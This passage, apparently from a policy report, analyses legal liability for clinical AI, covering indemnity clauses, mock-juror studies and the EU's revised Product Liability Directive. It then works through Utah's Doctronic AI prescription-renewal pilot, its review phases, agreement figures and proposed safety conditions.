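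Some developers accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, quotes its founder, Michael Abramoff, as saying that the company has for years advocated and practised taking responsibility for its system's output. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* reports an earlier AMA policy that developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. A developer can keep a promise to take responsibility more easily for a test with one narrow purpose than for a general-purpose agent. Responsibility for output also wouldn't cover a correct result sent to an old address.

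*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a 2025 white paper from the University of York and the research foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in Britain against claims, warned that clinicians may refuse to use AI tools if they have to absorb the legal risk. It proposed that tools offer information instead of recommendations, at least until product liability law changes. The concern is well founded, because Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and it is doubtful whether online software qualifies. But the Google study of physicians' plans suggested that much of the benefit comes from recommendations.

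*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* reproduces one Shenzhen hospital's own rules for dividing liability. Developers are responsible for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors that they fail to correct. Clinicians are responsible for the final decision, and for any harm that follows if they override a correct recommendation. The hospital is responsible for training, proper use and audit logs. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, a joint review divides the liability. Having these rules in writing before anyone is hurt is an advantage, but a developer is liable for a design flaw only if it is proven, whereas a clinician can be liable for disagreeing with software that turned out to be right.

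### Indemnity clauses and insurance

A contract can change who finally pays, whatever a court decides. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. Normally the vendor would bear $700,000, but if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the hospital bears the full $1 million. Another common term caps what the vendor owes the hospital, often at about a year's fees. If the cap is $100,000 and the hospital has paid the patient in full, it can recover only $100,000 from the vendor and bears the other $900,000.

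*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework targets vendors' indemnity clauses. These clauses pass liability from vendors to their customers, which weakens vendors' reason to prevent harm, and small clinics can seldom negotiate them away. Vendors can reasonably ask for some protection, because they can't stop a hospital from using a tool on the wrong patients. A fairer clause would make each side pay for harm caused by what it controls. Limiting indemnity would probably also raise prices, since vendors would have to cover more of the risk themselves.

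A vendor's liability does little for a patient if the vendor can't pay, which is the main argument for compulsory insurance. Insurers are used to doctors, whose mistakes are mostly independent, but one software fault can injure many people in the same week. In the earlier example of a renewal service that relied on old medicine lists, the fault would have caused about 20 serious bleeds if pharmacists had caught nothing. At $500,000 each, the claims would come to $10 million. A policy that pays at most $3 million a year would cover 30% of that. The required cover should therefore depend on how many patients a single fault could affect.

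Insurers also have reasons to demand good logs and to charge more for systems that fail often. Some companies are already buying cover, including Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance and is testing prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson told Tanner this might be a sign that technology companies will accept shared liability.

### Experiments on blame

Few cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask volunteers to judge invented ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with members of the American and German public and German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

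In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer receives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The hospital's AI system had recommended one or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose that the patient received:

| Dose given | AI's advice | American public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
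|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it agreed with the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. In all three groups, the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice got the lowest rating. AI support barely raised the German public's rating of a nonstandard dose, while German physicians rated a nonstandard dose that the AI supported as highly as standard care. Every average was above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant considered even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not.

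Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor who receives nonstandard advice does equally well by accepting or rejecting it. This conclusion is convincing for the American public, where the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.36. For German physicians, the upper end of the interval is 0.67, nearly the 0.72 points they took off for rejecting standard advice, so "equally" is too strong. The experiment also used a single cancer case, and participants rated how reasonable a decision was instead of reaching a verdict.

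*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports another experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which mock jurors did have to choose a side. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI system had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had missed it too, but the article doesn't give the size of the difference, so these figures alone don't show how much the disagreement with the AI hurt the radiologist's case.

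Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong, and they had good reason. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them show a real bleed. A radiologist who overrules the AI every time is right 95 times, but only the other five patients can sue, and a jury hears about one of them. Without the error rate, jurors don't know how often overruling the AI is the right decision. Bernstein fears that doctors will protect themselves by ordering needless scans, which in this example would be 95 for every five bleeds found.

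Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. A second reading takes time that a busy department may not have. The jurors may also have been rewarding the appearance of care, since the radiologist had missed the problem either way.

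Hospitals may also attract more blame for using AI. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, participants held a hospital more responsible when AI was involved in the harm than when a physician had acted alone, and said they were more likely to complain or take legal action. The effect was weaker when physicians had worked interactively with the AI, which meant combining its input with their own independent assessment, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. Even the arrangement the researchers call "autonomous" kept a physician in a limited oversight role. None of these experiments shows whom jurors would blame if no clinician had taken part.

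Clinicians expect the blame to stay with them. "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me,'" a physician told the interviewers in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026). They may be right for now. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes from *JAMA Health Forum*, noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. Doctors may also be negligent for ignoring AI if it becomes part of standard care, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026).

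### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on the vendor's own servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for counselling chatbots.

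A product is defective if it is less safe than people can rightly expect or than the law requires. Developers stay responsible for defects their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modifies a system, perhaps by retraining it, can take on the developer's liability. Companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but they cannot use a contract to take away the patient's claim.

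The largest change for patients concerns proof. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It is unclear whether this would help the twenty patients the retinal software missed, because a court would have to decide whether an even chance counts as "likely".

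The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide whether a chatbot company is liable under the directive when its chatbot's answers harm a patient. The company could argue that the answers are information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. It could also cite the court's 2021 ruling that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for printing harmful health advice. The patient seems to have the better argument, which is that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, and software is now expressly a product.

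Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Unless a later change is big enough to make them legally new, older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left the status of software unclear. If a country misses the deadline, its patients generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases.

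Suppose the woman on warfarin lives in a country that has met the deadline, and the prescribing service went on sale in 2027. She could ask the court to make the vendor disclose how its software checks for interactions. If the software had no rule for one of the best-known interactions in medicine, she would have strong evidence of a defect without having to show who had been careless. To recover damages from the clinic that ran the service, she would still have to prove negligence under national law.

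## AI prescription renewals in Utah as a worked case

Doctronic is an American company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026 it began renewing prescriptions for people in Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. Seven months later, doctors were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system was therefore still semi-autonomous, but the plan is for it to issue prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

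### Purpose and limits

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, Doctronic, the Office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025. Its stated purpose is to automate routine renewals and so reduce clinicians' workload, keep patients supplied with their medicines and widen access to care, without compromising safety or quality.

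The AI is allowed to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The original list of renewable medicines had 192 entries, ranging from vitamins to blood thinners.

This purpose identifies the patients and the conditions of use, but it has no comparator, no measurable health outcome and no accepted level of harm. Nobody can show that the pilot has compromised safety without knowing how much harm ordinary renewals do. A testable version might be that users will spend fewer days without their tablets than similar patients who ask a clinic for renewals, and that their rate of serious drug harms per 10,000 renewals will be no higher.

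### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the details and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

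The system must hand the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription, information conflicts, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. These triggers are sensible, but the agreement doesn't define "too complex" or set a deadline for a physician to accept the case. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support, which is little help if they are about to run out of tablets.

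The man in the earlier example, whose hospital had stopped his rivaroxaban because of a bleeding ulcer, could pass these checks. Rivaroxaban is on the list, he still has the bottle, and Surescripts may show nothing newer because a hospital can stop a drug without issuing another prescription. The system would have to learn about the ulcer from him. If he didn't mention it, a physician reading the chatbot's notes would probably approve the renewal too.

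### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal | After issue |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | After issue |

Later accounts differ from the agreement, which the state can amend in writing. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, phase one could cover 2,250 requests. Fierce Healthcare reports that phase two will check only 10% of cases. The first change would make the pilot safer and the second riskier, so the state should publish the current terms.

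The agreement's benchmarks for phase one are how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds requests for a physician from patients and pharmacists, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Neither the agreement nor the state's later letter, memorandum, status note and slides about the pilot set a passing score for any of these benchmarks. Doctronic could therefore move to the next phase with 91% physician agreement or 99%, depending on what officials consider good enough at the time.

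### The first results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the handovers overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

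| | Physician saw enough to renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI handed the case over | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the physicians agreed in about 85% of cases (kappa about 0.61), so the system was distinguishing between requests rather than approving them all. The 65 disputed renewals were not necessarily dangerous, but in a later phase they would have gone to a pharmacy before any physician had asked for the missing information.

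Doctronic publicises a higher figure, 97%. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it. This method can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because nobody sought a second opinion on the renewals the first physician approved. If second physicians had questioned 5% of those 655, about 33 more renewals would have been in dispute.

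The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the AI had gathered. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that they agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Agreement between physicians is the right baseline, but the result would be more convincing if outside physicians had judged the same patients from full records.

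According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the state had earlier given an even higher figure, saying that Doctronic's AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. The figure probably comes from a study cited in the company's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and it didn't test prescription renewals.

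Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the May percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Journalists later obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. This is far below the 72% in the data sheet, but the two figures may count different things, since some requests presumably stop at the identity check or involve a drug that isn't on the list. The state should publish at which step requests stop, because a patient who gives up halfway gets no benefit from the service.

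### What the reviews can detect

If physicians find no unsafe recommendation among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule. A fault that makes 1 renewal in 1,000 harmful has a 78% chance of not appearing in any of the 250 cases. Adding the 1,000 cases of phase two lowers that chance to 29% and, if physicians still find no unsafe recommendation, lowers the upper bound to 0.24%.

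Those figures hold only if reviewers recognise every unsafe renewal and the software stays the same. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, which could prevent some of the 87 unnecessary handovers.

Phase three reviews would detect very little at the pilot's current size. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or under 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would be about three to seven prescriptions a month. At seven a month, it would take 36 years to collect the 3,000 clean reviews needed to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals are unsafe. A physician could review all 67 in less than six hours a month, at five minutes each, so there is little reason to sample until the service is much larger.

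Under the agreement, a language model also checks every conversation and alerts physicians to dangerous interactions or signs that a patient is getting worse. This could catch errors that a small sample misses, but the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to measure how many it catches. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, although the state believes the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users.

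### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this review patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

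Other groups raised similar objections. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work. The patient's usual doctor may also not know about the renewal. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic sends its records to Surescripts but doesn't alert the doctor, so the patient has to.

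The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), refusing to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The refusal was reasonable for phase one, when prior review limits the danger and stopping the programme would leave some patients without a renewal. But the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, and the reply's only defence of those is a promise that each phase must prove safe before the next begins. Its claim that physician review ensures safe care is too strong, given how many errors physicians missed in Ratwani's simulations. The board was right that it should have been consulted before launch. In July,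 ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

### The case for access

In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argues that critics are comparing the AI with better care than many patients get. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

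The memorandum also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including cost. Faster renewals would not prevent all of those deaths, since people who miss their medicines often differ from other patients in ways that also affect their health. An earlier status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledges that the state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

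The argument for access is strongest for people who would otherwise run out of tablets. But the service is also open to people whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription and perhaps noticed a problem. Doctronic could ask each user what they would have done without the service, then report outcomes separately for the two groups.

### Missing records and risky drugs

According to the memorandum, the main clinical weakness is that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but may not show a new kidney problem, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The Office considered requiring every patient to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment. It recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients decline, because requiring either would exclude some of the people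 who most need the service.

Part of its reasoning is that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. That is hard to reconcile with the list. The memorandum itself notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and it proposes requiring laboratory results before the system renews several others:

| Medicine | Proposed change |
|---|---|
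| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new drugs and procedures before each refill, and hand over if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short courses autonomously. Require a physician visit at day 60 for long-term prednisone, then one every three months |
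| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The bleeding questions would make a handover much more likely for the man on rivaroxaban, provided he answered them accurately. His hospital records would be a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on his memory. The state should require records or an appointment for blood thinners, even if it lets patients taking allergy tablets decline both.

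According to the slides for the medical board, the state has removed one drug and clarified the process for certain others. The slides don't name the removed drug, but it was presumably flecainide.

### Grading and reporting

Doctronic grades the risk when its AI and a physician disagree. About three months into the pilot, the state reported that every graded case was "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company used a published rating method, but the agreement doesn't specify a severity scale or a grade at which the pilot must pause. Two outside clinicians should grade these cases independently, since the company has an interest in low grades.

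Every month Doctronic must report to the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of them were reviewed by physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. The report must also include complaints and a random selection of conversations. Patients must receive contact details for complaining directly to the state, which is a useful check on the company's own reports.

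The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to look for harm. A patient who bleeds and goes to hospital may never tell the chatbot. Phoning every patient a week after a renewal would be practical at 67 renewals a month.

### Who answers for an error

The Division of Professional Licensing has agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice while Doctronic follows the agreement. It also will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal without having had direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who had never read it, and the Division would take no action.

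The agreement doesn't waive a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such terms could discourage an injured patient from suing, whether or not a court would have enforced them. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the slides for the medical board list updated terms that clarify liability.

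Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but the agreement doesn't require it or set a minimum amount. Patients are therefore at risk of going uncompensated if the company lets its coverage lapse or if one fault injures many people. Stanford professor Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, also considers the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors.

Whether the FDA should regulate the service as a medical device is also unsettled. Doctronic's executives regard it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But a state can waive only its own rules, according to the law professor Sara Gerke in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot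 Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. If nobody treats the service as a device, the main reporting duty comes from the state contract, so the contract's lack of a deadline matters more.

### New pilots and a draft law

Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI will issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

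Nolla's AI chooses the treatment itself, whereas Doctronic's continues one a clinician has already chosen. But Nolla's can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake is less likely to be deadly than one with a blood thinner. Its first stage is very small, and 100 reviews that found no errors would still leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate.

The state is also adding independent checks. The October launch included outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations with contracts to test tools and report back. The state had already begun an independent review of Doctronic's data.

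In November the Office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not count. Doctronic's second and third phases would therefore be autonomous under the law and legal only with a state agreement like the present one. Whoever controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability. This would answer much of Mello's criticism, but the Office says the text may change.

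### Whether the pilot should continue

Either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The original 12-month term expired in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running in December, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows, of up to 12 months.

The evidence supports continuing with a physician's approval before each renewal, but not yet moving the whole drug list to phase two. The conditions in this table are proposals:

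| Task | Judgement | Condition for phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Too vague to test | Name a comparator, a health outcome and a maximum rate of serious harm |
| Detection | Good in phase one, poor in phase three | Review every renewal, and start the count again after a major software change |
| Grading | Depends on the company | Have two outside clinicians grade each disagreement |
| Handover | Sensible triggers, no deadlines | Set a time limit for each trigger and track whether a clinician accepts the case |
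| Reporting | Regular, but passive about harm | Phone patients, and report serious harm to the state within 24 hours |
| Responsibility | Patients can sue, but cover is optional | Require insurance large enough for a fault that injures many patients |

The state could move allergy tablets and vitamins into phase two first, because an error with them is less likely to cause serious harm. Blood thinners should stay in phase one until Doctronic can see the patient's records and outside reviewers have checked far more than 250 renewals.
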